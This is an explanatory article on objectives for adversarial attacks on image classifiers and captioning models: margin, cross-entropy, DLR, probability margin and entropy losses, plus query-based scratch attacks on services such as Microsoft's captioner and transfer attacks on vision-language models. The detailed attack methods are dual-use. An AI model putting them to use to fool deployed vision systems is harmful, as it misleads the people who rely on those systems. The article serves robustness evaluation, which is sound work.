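# Margin loss, confidence minimisation and other objectives for attacking image classifiers and captioning systems

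## Classifiers, captioning systems and what an attacker can see

An adversarial attack on an image model searches for a small change to a picture that makes the model get the picture wrong. The change may be a faint pattern over the whole image or a few hundred recoloured pixels, and a person can usually still recognise what the image shows. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) dates early examples, against spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that they could attack neural networks by defining a number that measures the attacker's progress and using an optimiser to improve it. Researchers call that number the objective, or the loss. The objectives an attacker can use depend on what the model returns.

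Captioning services differ in whether they return a confidence figure with the caption. Microsoft's documentation for its Image Analysis 4.0 service gives an example response with one sentence, "a man pointing at a screen", and one confidence figure, 0.489. Other systems return only the sentence. The difference matters to an attacker because the confidence figure can fall slightly while the sentence stays the same, and a search can use those small drops as guidance.

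### From an image to a label

A classifier sorts images into a list of classes that its developers fixed before training. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has ten classes; ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of the experiments in this field, has 1,000. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, split the computation into two stages. The layers of the network turn the pixel values into one raw score per class, the logit. A last step, the softmax, then rescales the logits so that they are all positive and sum to one:

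probability of class i = exp(logit of i) / (sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

The model's answer is the class with the highest value.

Suppose a model has three classes, plane, bird and boat, and its logits for a photograph of a plane are 4, 3 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 and the model predicts "plane". The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 104, 103 and 100 would give the same three values. These values sum to 1, but the softmax doesn't ensure that a model is right 72% of the time when it outputs 0.72.

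### From an image to a sentence

A captioning model produces a sentence one word at a time. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes an early neural version built at Google. One network condenses the image into a list of numbers. A second network starts from those numbers and outputs a softmax probability for every word in its vocabulary. The system picks a word, feeds it back in, and gets a new set of probabilities for the next position, repeating this until it picks a special stop word. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the image and the words before it. This product shrinks quickly as captions get longer, so a ten-word caption whose words each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only about 0.35.

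Systems differ in how they pick each word. The simplest rule takes the most probable one each time. Vinyals and colleagues instead used beam search, which kept the 20 best partial sentences at every step. They found that the simple rule scored about two points lower on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with captions written by people. *Beyond Self-Attention* (Ghosh and Kisku, 2026) describes a captioning model that still uses the simple rule, selecting the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) until it produces an end token. General vision-language models, which answer questions about images as well as describing them, work the same way. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) explains that models such as LLaVA compute a vector of logits over the vocabulary, apply a softmax, then either take the top token or draw one at random. A random draw can produce different sentences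 for the same image.

A captioning model computes thousands of logits and softmax probabilities for each word, but it has no fixed list of possible captions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word strings. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) considered treating each caption as a separate class but rejected the idea because the classes could outnumber the training images and two descriptions of the same scene would count as different classes.

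The confidence score that a service attaches to its caption is distinct from the model's word probabilities. The provider may compute the score from those probabilities or in some other way, so it may not be a softmax probability.

### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Without the limits the task would be trivial, because an attacker could paste a photograph of a bird over one of a plane. The limit is called the perturbation budget, and Carlini and Wagner list three common ways to measure it. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

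The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can differ sharply for the same picture. Suppose a grey image has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L0, L2 and L∞ of 1. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 also gives an L2 of 1, but the L0 is 10,000 and the L∞ is only 0.01, and few people would notice the change. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly. They made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step on a scale of 256.

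Other attacks make plainly visible changes to the image. In *Adversarial Scratches*, Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) draw a few brightly coloured curves across an image and cap the number of pixels the curves may cover, at 399 in one of their main experiments. The curves resemble graffiti or minor damage, and someone could in principle draw them on a real road sign with a marker pen.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as making a classifier label a plane as a boat. Targeted attacks are harder. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as roughly equivalent to running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) applies the same definitions to models that take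 in images and write text. The untargeted attacker looks for the change within the perturbation budget that moves the output furthest from the true answer, and the targeted attacker looks for the change that moves it closest to the chosen answer.

Studies then report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that meet the study's criterion. Giulivi and colleagues call it the fooling rate. They first discard every image that the model already gets wrong, as is common, because otherwise the model's own errors would count as successful attacks.

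### Why success alone is a poor guide

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) explains why directly optimising for misclassification fails. Whether the model gets the image wrong is a step function of the change made to the image, flat at "no" over a wide region and then abruptly "yes". A small change almost never alters the label, so a search in the flat region cannot tell which directions are promising.

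Class scores remove the flat part. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. In the plane example, the logit margin is 4 − 3 = 1, and the probability margin is about 0.46 (0.72 − 0.27, calculated from the unrounded values). When an attack minimises the margin, researchers call it the margin loss.

The model chooses the highest-scoring class, so its answer is right when the margin is positive and wrong when the margin is negative. A margin of zero means that the correct class ties with the highest-scoring of the other classes. Because the softmax keeps the classes in the same order, the logit margin and the probability margin always have the same sign, although they shrink at different rates.

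Suppose the attacker now tries three changes to the photograph:

| Image | Logits (plane, bird, boat) | Answer | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 3, 0 | plane | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Change A | 4.1, 2.9, 0 | plane | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| Change B | 3.8, 3.3, 0 | plane | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Change C | 3.4, 3.6, 0 | bird | −0.2 | −0.10 |

An attacker who sees only the predicted class cannot distinguish A or B from the original, but one who sees the margin can. A increased the margin for "plane", while B halved it, moving halfway to the point where the prediction changes, so the next attempt should start from B. A targeted attack computes the same difference with the target class in place of the correct one, and tries to increase it rather than reduce it.

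Yes-or-no answers become useful once the attacker has found one altered image that fools the model. Cheng and colleagues pick a direction in the space of images, move along it until the label flips, and find the distance to the flip by repeated halving. That distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so they can search for the direction in which it is shortest. This gives them a continuous objective built from labels alone. Against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, their search took about 237,000 queries to bring the average L2 change down to 3.11, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the model's internals, reached 1.94. With captions, somebody must first decide which new sentences count as wrong before the attacker can look for a flip.

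### Four levels of access

How much an attacker can read therefore settles which objectives are available.

| Level of access | What the attacker can read | Can the attacker compute the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Weights, logits and gradients | Yes for a classifier; for a captioning model, word by word |
| All class scores | A score for every class, no gradients | Yes |
| One caption with one confidence number | A sentence and a single figure | No |
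| Text alone | A sentence | No |

The gradient in the row for full access is a list of how fast the objective rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker who has it can improve all the pixels at once. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial model, but NIST studies it anyway because it tests a system against the worst case.

Researchers usually call full access to a model "white-box" and query-only access "black-box". Jain and colleagues tabulated experiments from 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box; the others fall in between or mix the two. "Black-box" is too coarse a label here because it covers both an attacker who reads 1,000 class scores per query and one who reads a single sentence. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final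 label. For captioning systems, the equivalent of a decision-based attack is one that uses only the output text.

A caption with one confidence number fits neither term well. The attacker gets a score only for the caption the service chose, and can't compute a margin without a score for a rival caption. Giulivi and colleagues had this problem when they moved from classifiers to Microsoft's captioning service, and they switched to a different objective. Some services return slightly more. According to Microsoft's *Image descriptions*, a page of the Azure Vision documentation, one feature returns several descriptions of an image, each with its own confidence, in descending order. But the second description may be a paraphrase of the first, in which case the gap between their scores doesn't measure how close the service is to a mistake.

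When a system returns only text, attackers often optimise their images on a different model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), for instance, alters images using ALBEF, a smaller vision-language model, as the surrogate (a model the attacker fully controls). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other systems then caption the altered images, and a separate model, CLIP, scores how well each caption fits its image.

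### Searching without gradients

An attacker who has no gradients but receives a number from the model can still search by trial and error. The attacker queries the model with a changed image and keeps the change if the objective improves on the best so far. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) fit all 29 query-based attacks in the benchmark *BlackboxBench* into a single loop of this kind. The methods differ mainly in how they propose the next change: some draw at random, while others generate new candidates from the more successful earlier ones. Giulivi and colleagues could switch between four optimisers without changing the rest of their attack, because the optimiser handles only a short list of numbers describing the scratch and the one number that comes back. This kind of search can take many queries. Giulivi and colleagues allow up to 10,000 per image when they attack classifiers on their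 own machines, but online services limit the rate of queries, so they attacked Microsoft's service with only one photograph.

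## Attacks with full access to a classifier: cross-entropy, logit margin and probability margin

An attacker with full access can compute gradients, and the standard attack is then projected gradient descent (PGD). When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, each step of PGD moves every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount, according to the sign of its gradient, then trims any change that exceeds the budget. PGD often runs for 100 steps or more. Researchers who test defences this way report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Stronger attacks give lower robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

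PGD works with any loss. Cross-entropy was the usual choice for years, and it fails in two separate ways.

### Why cross-entropy stalls on a confident model

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class. With z for logits, p for softmax probabilities and y for the right class:

cross-entropy = −log(p_y) = −z_y + log(sum of exp(z_i) over all classes)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit is that class's probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore write the gradient as follows, where ∇z_i is how fast the logit of class i changes as each pixel gets brighter:

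∇cross-entropy = −(1 − p_y) × ∇z_y + (sum of p_i × ∇z_i over the wrong classes)

Moving along this gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so every weight in the gradient shrinks as p_y approaches 1. For the photograph of the plane, with logits of 4, 3 and 0, the weights are −0.28 on plane, 0.27 on bird and 0.01 on boat.

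Multiplying all the model's logits by ten keeps the classes in the same order, so the model's prediction for each image doesn't change. But the logits for the plane become 40, 30 and 0, and 1 − p_y falls from about 0.28 to about 0.00005. Each logit also becomes ten times as sensitive to changes in a pixel, which partly offsets this drop, but the gradient is still about 600 times smaller.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures of cross-entropy to rounding and underflow. A small gradient alone would not stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. But in 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class leads the next-highest class by about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient term that should lower it becomes zero. Once the lead passes about 100, the other classes' probabilities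 are too small to store, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD has no direction to step in.

*Defensive distillation*, an early defence, had this effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then removes the division when the network is used, which leaves the logits roughly T times too large. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that the method shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10^30, and presented this as reduced sensitivity to small changes. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the logits on handwritten digits with T set to 100, and found that their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack reached its target class on only 0.45% of images. When they divided the logits by 100 again before taking the gradient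 and simplified the rule for choosing pixels, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, and the distilled network was no harder to fool than an ordinary one.

### A high loss with the right answer

Cross-entropy can also mislead an attacker when the model is unsure, even without numerical errors. With ten classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 is compatible with either a right or a wrong answer. Below 0.69, the right class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. Above 2.30, the right class has less than a tenth, so another class must be ahead.

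Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made two altered versions of one image under the same budget:

| | Right class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | 0.40 | still correct |
| Version 2 | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | −0.50 | fooled |

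An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers version 1, which does not cause a misclassification. In version 1, the probability taken from the right class is spread over nine other classes, none of which gets enough to become the top prediction. The logit margin ranks the two versions correctly because its sign always shows whether the image is misclassified. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) states this formally, counting a tie as an error.

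A three-class example in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that maximising cross-entropy can miss a successful attack even with a perfect optimiser. The input is a point (x1, x2), and the three logits are −x2, −x1 and x1. At the starting point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8. The move that maximises cross-entropy ends at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the first class still wins. The move that minimises the margin goes diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57 and the third class wins. Cross-entropy is lower there, at 0.92 against 0.97, because the diagonal move raises the third logit but lowers the second.

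Liu and colleagues compared PGD with cross-entropy against an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's margin, running each for 500 steps on one adversarially trained model (a model trained on attacked images). Both attacks broke 54.71% of the images. The margin attack alone broke a further 1.57%, and cross-entropy alone broke a further 1.84%. The two losses therefore missed about the same number of images on this model.

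### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The logit margin became a standard attack loss through the comparison that Carlini and Wagner made in 2016. Their attacks were targeted, and they looked for the smallest change that would work, by minimising a sum:

size of the change + c × objective

The constant c sets how much the objective counts. They tried seven objectives on 1,000 random cases from MNIST. The figures below are for four of those objectives, with randomly chosen target classes and the same method of keeping pixel values valid. The average change covers successful attacks only.

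| Objective to minimise | Success rate | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy towards the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Best other probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| Best other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 |

The two probability objectives in the middle rows failed on about half the cases, so their averages leave out the hard images. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers had recommended most often, always succeeded but needed larger changes than the logit margin.

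Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the constant c. Between the original image and an adversarial one, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large later on, when it makes the objective outweigh keeping the change small. With logits, the gradient hardly varies, so one constant works throughout.

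Their final objective added a floor:

max(best other logit − target's logit, −κ)

When κ is zero, the objective stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest other logit. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target logit exceeds that logit by κ, which produces an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with more confidence. Later authors used the untargeted version in PGD and usually call it the CW loss.

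### Dividing out the scale

By 2020 many published defences had passed tests with PGD and cross-entropy, but other researchers later broke them. Croce and Hein showed how much the scale of the logits could contribute to such misleading results. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy against a published CIFAR-10 defence on 1,000 test images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the model's predictions. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. With the logits scaled down, the same attack worked and the measured robustness fell sharply.

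Yu and colleagues later published figures for a model trained with the same defence. It classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.1% under PGD with cross-entropy, which would have made it exceptionally robust, but it fell to 40.1% under PGD with the logit margin.

The logit margin has no exponentials, so it escapes this problem in practice. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies its gradient by ten and leaves every sign unchanged. Its value still depends on the scale, though, and Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They proposed the *difference-of-logits ratio*, or DLR, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. With the sign set so that the attacker drives it down:

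DLR = (right class's logit − best other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the plane, this ratio is (4 − 3) / (4 − 0) = 0.25. With logits of 40, 30 and 0 it is 10 / 40, again 0.25. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the ratio either. It lies between 0 and 1 while the answer is right and drops below zero when the answer is wrong. Computing it requires at least three classes.

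Besides removing the scale, the denominator lets an attacker lower the ratio by reducing the third class's score, as well as by closing the gap between the top two classes. Croce and Hein wanted this effect because it favours images on which a single rival scores close to the right class and well above the rest.

They compared the three losses on 43 defended models, using plain PGD and their own version, Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. With Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% under cross-entropy, 49.5% under the logit margin and 48.5% under DLR. But on individual models the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. When the budget limited the L2 distance instead, the choice of loss made little difference.

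Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on both cross-entropy and a targeted form of DLR with two attacks of other kinds. It counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. For 13 of the published models they tested, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

### The probability margin

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to the probability margin, basing their argument on how the losses relate to one another. The probability margin is closely related to the objective that reached only 44% in Carlini and Wagner's table.

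Let r be the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score. The log of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class. That term cancels when one log is subtracted from another, so:

logit margin = z_y − z_r = log(p_y) − log(p_r)

An untargeted cross-entropy attack lowers log(p_y), and a targeted one aimed at the runner-up raises log(p_r). Lowering the logit margin does both at once with equal weight. For the plane, the cross-entropy is 0.33 for the right class and 1.33 for the runner-up, and the difference is the margin of 1.

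The probability margin is p_y − p_r. The gradient of any positive quantity equals the quantity times the gradient of its log, which gives:

∇(probability margin) = p_y × ∇log(p_y) − p_r × ∇log(p_r)

These are the same two terms, now weighted by the probabilities of the two classes. For the plane, the term that pushes away from "plane" has weight 0.72, and the term that pulls towards "bird" has weight 0.27. The weights become more equal as the attack brings the two probabilities closer together.

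The losses differ in what they do to the remaining classes. The table gives the direction in which each loss pushes the three logits in the plane example, scaled so that the push on "bird" is 1:

| Loss | Plane | Bird | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1.05 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Probability margin | −1.02 | 1 | +0.02 |

Cross-entropy raises the boat logit slightly along with the bird logit, the logit margin does not act on the boat logit, and DLR lowers it. The probability margin falls between cross-entropy and the logit margin. Its weight on each remaining class is that class's probability times p_y − p_r, which shrinks to zero as the probabilities of the correct class and the runner-up become equal. At that point, its direction is identical to that of the logit margin. The attack therefore raises several wrong classes at first,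 then concentrates on the runner-up. These differences are slight with three classes, but an ImageNet model has 998 remaining classes, which can have more total probability than the runner-up.

### Tests on 29 defended models

Xie and colleagues tested the losses on 29 adversarially trained models from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Ten were for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes) and eleven for ImageNet. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. They used the same 100-step PGD procedure for every loss. The table shows averages of the robust accuracies they report for each model. It also includes a rescaled cross-entropy and, for reference, AutoAttack, which takes about 4,900 steps.

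| Average robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.5 | 41.1 | 56.7 |
| DLR | 68.6 | 38.4 | 56.3 |
| Logit margin | 68.6 | 38.2 | 55.6 |
| Probability margin | 68.3 | 37.7 | 54.3 |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | 67.7 | 37.1 | 54.2 |
| AutoAttack | 67.4 | 36.8 | 53.5 |

The probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 models. Its lead over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points, averaging about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet. The lead grew with the number of classes, as one would expect if classes other than the two in the margin matter. The ranking was the same when Xie and colleagues replaced PGD with Auto-PGD. Changing the relative weight of the two probabilities by up to half changed robust accuracy by less than one point on the six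 models they tried.

Cross-entropy did poorly on average, but it beat DLR on eight of the eleven ImageNet models and the logit margin on three. Two defences that mix the outputs of two classifiers account for much of its poor averages. The ImageNet defence still classified 67.6% of images correctly after the cross-entropy attack, compared with 59.2% after the probability margin attack.

The choice of loss matters less when the search procedure is better. The full *Probability Margin Attack* of Xie and colleagues optimises only one of the two probabilities for its first 25 steps, then the margin between them for the other 75. An earlier attack uses the same two stages with logits. Switching from the logit margin to the probability margin lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 1.4 points with plain PGD, but by only 0.3 points with the two-stage procedure. The two-stage attack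 on probabilities came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models, in about 3% of the running time.

The gap between losses can be wider on other images. Xie and colleagues also attacked five of the ImageNet models on a million captioned photographs from the web, counting any change in the model's prediction as a success. Plain PGD with cross-entropy overstated robustness by 3.6 to 11.9 points compared with the Probability Margin Attack.

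### Whether the probability margin saturates

The probability margin is built from softmax probabilities, so it can saturate as well. When the plane's logits are 40, 30 and 0, the margin is 0.9999, close to its maximum of 1, and the weight on the plane's logit falls from 0.39 to 0.00009, only twice the weight under cross-entropy. Both terms of the gradient shrink when the model is very confident. The first is nearly the same as the cross-entropy term, which shrinks with 1 − p_y, and the second is multiplied by the runner-up's probability, which cannot exceed 1 − p_y. The probability margin would probably fail in much the same way on the defence that Croce and Hein rescaled.

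The 29 models are unlikely to include such a case. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes DLR, so a model whose only defence was inflated logits would not reach the top. Adversarial training also tends to produce less confident models.

The rescaled cross-entropy in the table gives a partial check. At each step, it divides all the logits by the current gap between the two largest, treated as a fixed number, before computing ordinary cross-entropy. Logits of 40, 30 and 0 become 4, 3 and 0, which restores the factor of 0.28. In the same PGD procedure, this loss beat the probability margin by 0.3 to 0.8 points on 28 of the 29 models, but was 3.3 points worse on the mixed ImageNet defence. The probability margin was therefore the best of the four unscaled losses, but not the best single loss in the study.

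Saturation may explain why the probability margin did worse by those fractions of a point, but rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the rival classes. If two classes are only 0.5 logits apart, dividing the logits by that difference doubles every gap and concentrates the gradient on the runner-up. If they are 5 apart, the division shrinks the gaps and spreads the gradient more widely. The gain could come from reduced saturation or from this change in weighting. A test that rescaled the logits before computing the probability margin would help to separate the two effects.

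### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of losses under one procedure, with 30 combinations of defended model and budget. Cross-entropy beat the logit margin on 12 of the 30, including all five MNIST models. They also derived the scaling that minimises rounding error at each step, to replace the fixed rule that Xie and colleagues had tested. Cross-entropy with this scaling beat the logit margin on 29 of the 30 and ordinary cross-entropy also on 29, and the difference in each exception was at most 0.05 points. But the derived scaling improved on the fixed one by only a few hundredths of a point in most cases, so the exact scale seems to matter little as long as the attacker rescales at all.

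Results on one of their models give reason not to read too much into any of these rankings. On a CIFAR-10 model defended by MMA training, every loss left between 47% and 49% of images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 39.8%. All the losses therefore overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by at least seven points, which is more than most of the differences between them.

Liu and colleagues treat the probability margin as the right goal but argue that attacks which optimise it directly get stuck. Their method, *Sequential Difference Maximization*, first lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage lowers the probability of one of the weaker wrong classes, so that the leading wrong class can gain what they lose. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Sequential Difference Maximization*. It succeeded on 2.8 percentage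 points more images than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 1.6 points more than Auto-PGD with DLR. Liu and colleagues compared neither version with an attack that uses the plain probability margin, so their results don't test the claim that such attacks get stuck. Xie and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of that claim, since the plain loss did better than the alternatives that Liu and colleagues used as baselines. But Xie and colleagues' two-stage attack improved on the plain loss by approaching the goal one probability at a time, much as Liu and colleagues recommend.

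People who evaluate defences have mostly stopped looking for one best loss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries among a pool of attacks, with the aim of finding the smallest successful changes on 17 defended models. For three of the four ways of measuring distance, the pool included Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, and the algorithm allocated queries to both. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel, it allocated 2,400 of 4,000 queries to DLR and 800 to cross-entropy. The pool had no attack based on the probability margin. Under the same kind of limit, the resulting mixture with 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of 13 models that the algorithm had not used. Routine practice is similar. For example, *CARD*, a defence paper from October 2026, reports results for PGD with cross-entropy,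 a 20-step attack with the CW margin, and AutoAttack.

Running several losses is sensible for a tester with full access, because 100 extra steps take little compute and an image counts as broken if any loss breaks it. An attacker who must limit queries has more reason to choose one loss, and the choice can matter more without gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports a test in which a random search succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin.

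## Attacks that see only class scores, and defences that distort the scores

An attacker who sees only class scores can compute the margin of any image but not the margin's gradient. Each query therefore measures how well one altered image did, without showing which pixels to change next. A standard ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels with three colour values each, far too many to test one by one. Some attackers therefore use only changes that a few numbers can describe, and choose those numbers with an optimiser that compares margins.

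### A scratch with nine parameters

The scratches that Giulivi and colleagues draw are quadratic Bézier curves, a standard tool of computer graphics. Three points define each curve. It starts at the first point, P0, ends at the third, P2, and bends towards the second, P1:

position at t = (1 − t)² × P0 + 2t(1 − t) × P1 + t² × P2, as t runs from 0 to 1

The three points have two coordinates each, and the scratch has one red, one green and one blue value, which makes nine parameters. The attack sets each colour value to 0 or 255, so a scratch is black, white or one of six vivid colours.

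In each round, the optimiser proposes nine numbers and the attacker's program draws the curve. If the curve is too long or leaves the area that the attacker may change, the program cuts it to fit. A piece of a Bézier curve is itself a Bézier curve, so the shortened curve is still a valid scratch. The program sends the scratched image to the classifier and computes the probability margin from the scores. If the margin is below zero, the model has misclassified the image and the search stops. Otherwise, the program returns only the margin to the optimiser, which uses it to choose the next proposal.

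A targeted version needs a different objective. Giulivi and colleagues suggest a cross-entropy loss towards the chosen class. The value of this loss doesn't show when the attack has succeeded, so the attacker also has to check the predicted class.

### Results on photographs and traffic signs

Giulivi and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three scratches of up to 133 pixels each, which gives the optimiser 27 parameters. They compared the results with published figures for attacks that alter a 20-by-20-pixel patch, so the pixel limits were almost equal (399 and 400). Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

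| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP with estimated gradients (patch) | 40.6% | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| PatchAttack (patch) | 49.6% | 5,722 | 5,280 |
| Patch-RS (patch) | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| Three scratches | 97.9% | 302 | 27 |

The difference in queries is probably smaller than the table suggests. Giulivi and colleagues counted only successful attacks, whereas the patch figures seem to count each failure as 10,000 queries. A median of exactly 10,000 for an attack that fails on most images is hard to explain otherwise. If so, Patch-RS averaged about 950 queries on its successful attacks, still three times as many as the scratches needed.

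A second test used photographs of traffic signs in 58 classes. Giulivi and colleagues outlined the sign by hand in more than 100 images and allowed changes only inside the outline. The scratch attack succeeded on every image, with a median of 6 queries. Patch-RS, modified to stay on the sign, succeeded on 97.5% of images, with a median of 195 queries. All the scratches were digital, so the test doesn't show whether a painted scratch would work from different angles or in different light.

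On half of the traffic signs, the optimiser had seen at most five margins before it succeeded, which is too few to learn much about 27 parameters. Those images were easy to break with bright scratches. The margin objective can only have made a difference on the harder images, which raise the average to 68 queries on the signs and 302 on ImageNet.

The attack's success rate on ImageNet varied considerably with the optimiser. Random search, which repeatedly alters the best scratches found so far, succeeded on 83.6% of images. Particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best positions it has found, reached 90.5%. Differential evolution, which builds new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, reached 93.9%. Neuro-genetic optimisation, a more elaborate evolutionary method from the Nevergrad software library, reached 97.9%.

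These results help explain the scratch attack's lead over patches. Patch-RS uses the same probability margin as the scratch attack, and it uses the random search that Giulivi and colleagues adapted for their comparison. With that type of search, scratches beat patches by only 4 points (83.6% against 79.5%). The other 14 points came from changing the optimiser, and a better optimiser might have helped patches too.

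The small number of parameters, which Giulivi and colleagues credit for much of their success, can't be the whole explanation. An attack that may recolour any 400 pixels, and so has about 2,000 parameters, did slightly better under the same margin, succeeding on 99.9% of images with a median of 25 queries. With a limit of 50 pixels, it succeeded on 83.9% of images, compared with 55.8% for a single scratch. Colour also seems important. Scratches in shades of grey succeeded on 92.4% of images, and scratches in colours taken from the photograph on 87.7%. Straightening the curves into lines made less difference, and the attack still succeeded on 96.3%.

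### The 2019 version and its entropy objective

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, described an earlier form of the attack, and most of them later worked on the 2022 version. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 they ran targeted attacks, maximising

log(target's probability) − 50 × log(right class's probability)

With equal weights, the objective would be the target's logit minus the right class's logit. The factor of 50, chosen by trying different values, puts nearly all the weight on lowering the right class's score. Three curved scratches succeeded on 92% of images, with about 900 queries on average.

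On ImageNet this objective made too little progress, even after several hundred rounds. Jere and colleagues switched to an untargeted attack and maximised the entropy of the scores:

entropy = −(sum of p_i × log(p_i) over all classes)

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. Raising it reduces the model's confidence, which often precedes a mistake.

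But entropy doesn't depend on which class is right. For the photograph of the plane, probabilities of 0.72 for plane, 0.27 for bird and 0.01 for boat have an entropy of 0.64. Swapping the first two gives a successful attack with the same entropy. Maximising entropy can even favour a correct classification over a wrong one. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where plane is still the top class, have an entropy of 1.09, which is higher than the 0.52 for probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, where the top class is bird.

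With 1,000 classes, the objective also goes much further than the attack requires. A tie between two classes, which has an entropy of 0.69, is enough to bring the model to the point of error. Reaching the maximum entropy of 6.9 requires spreading the probability evenly over all 1,000 classes.

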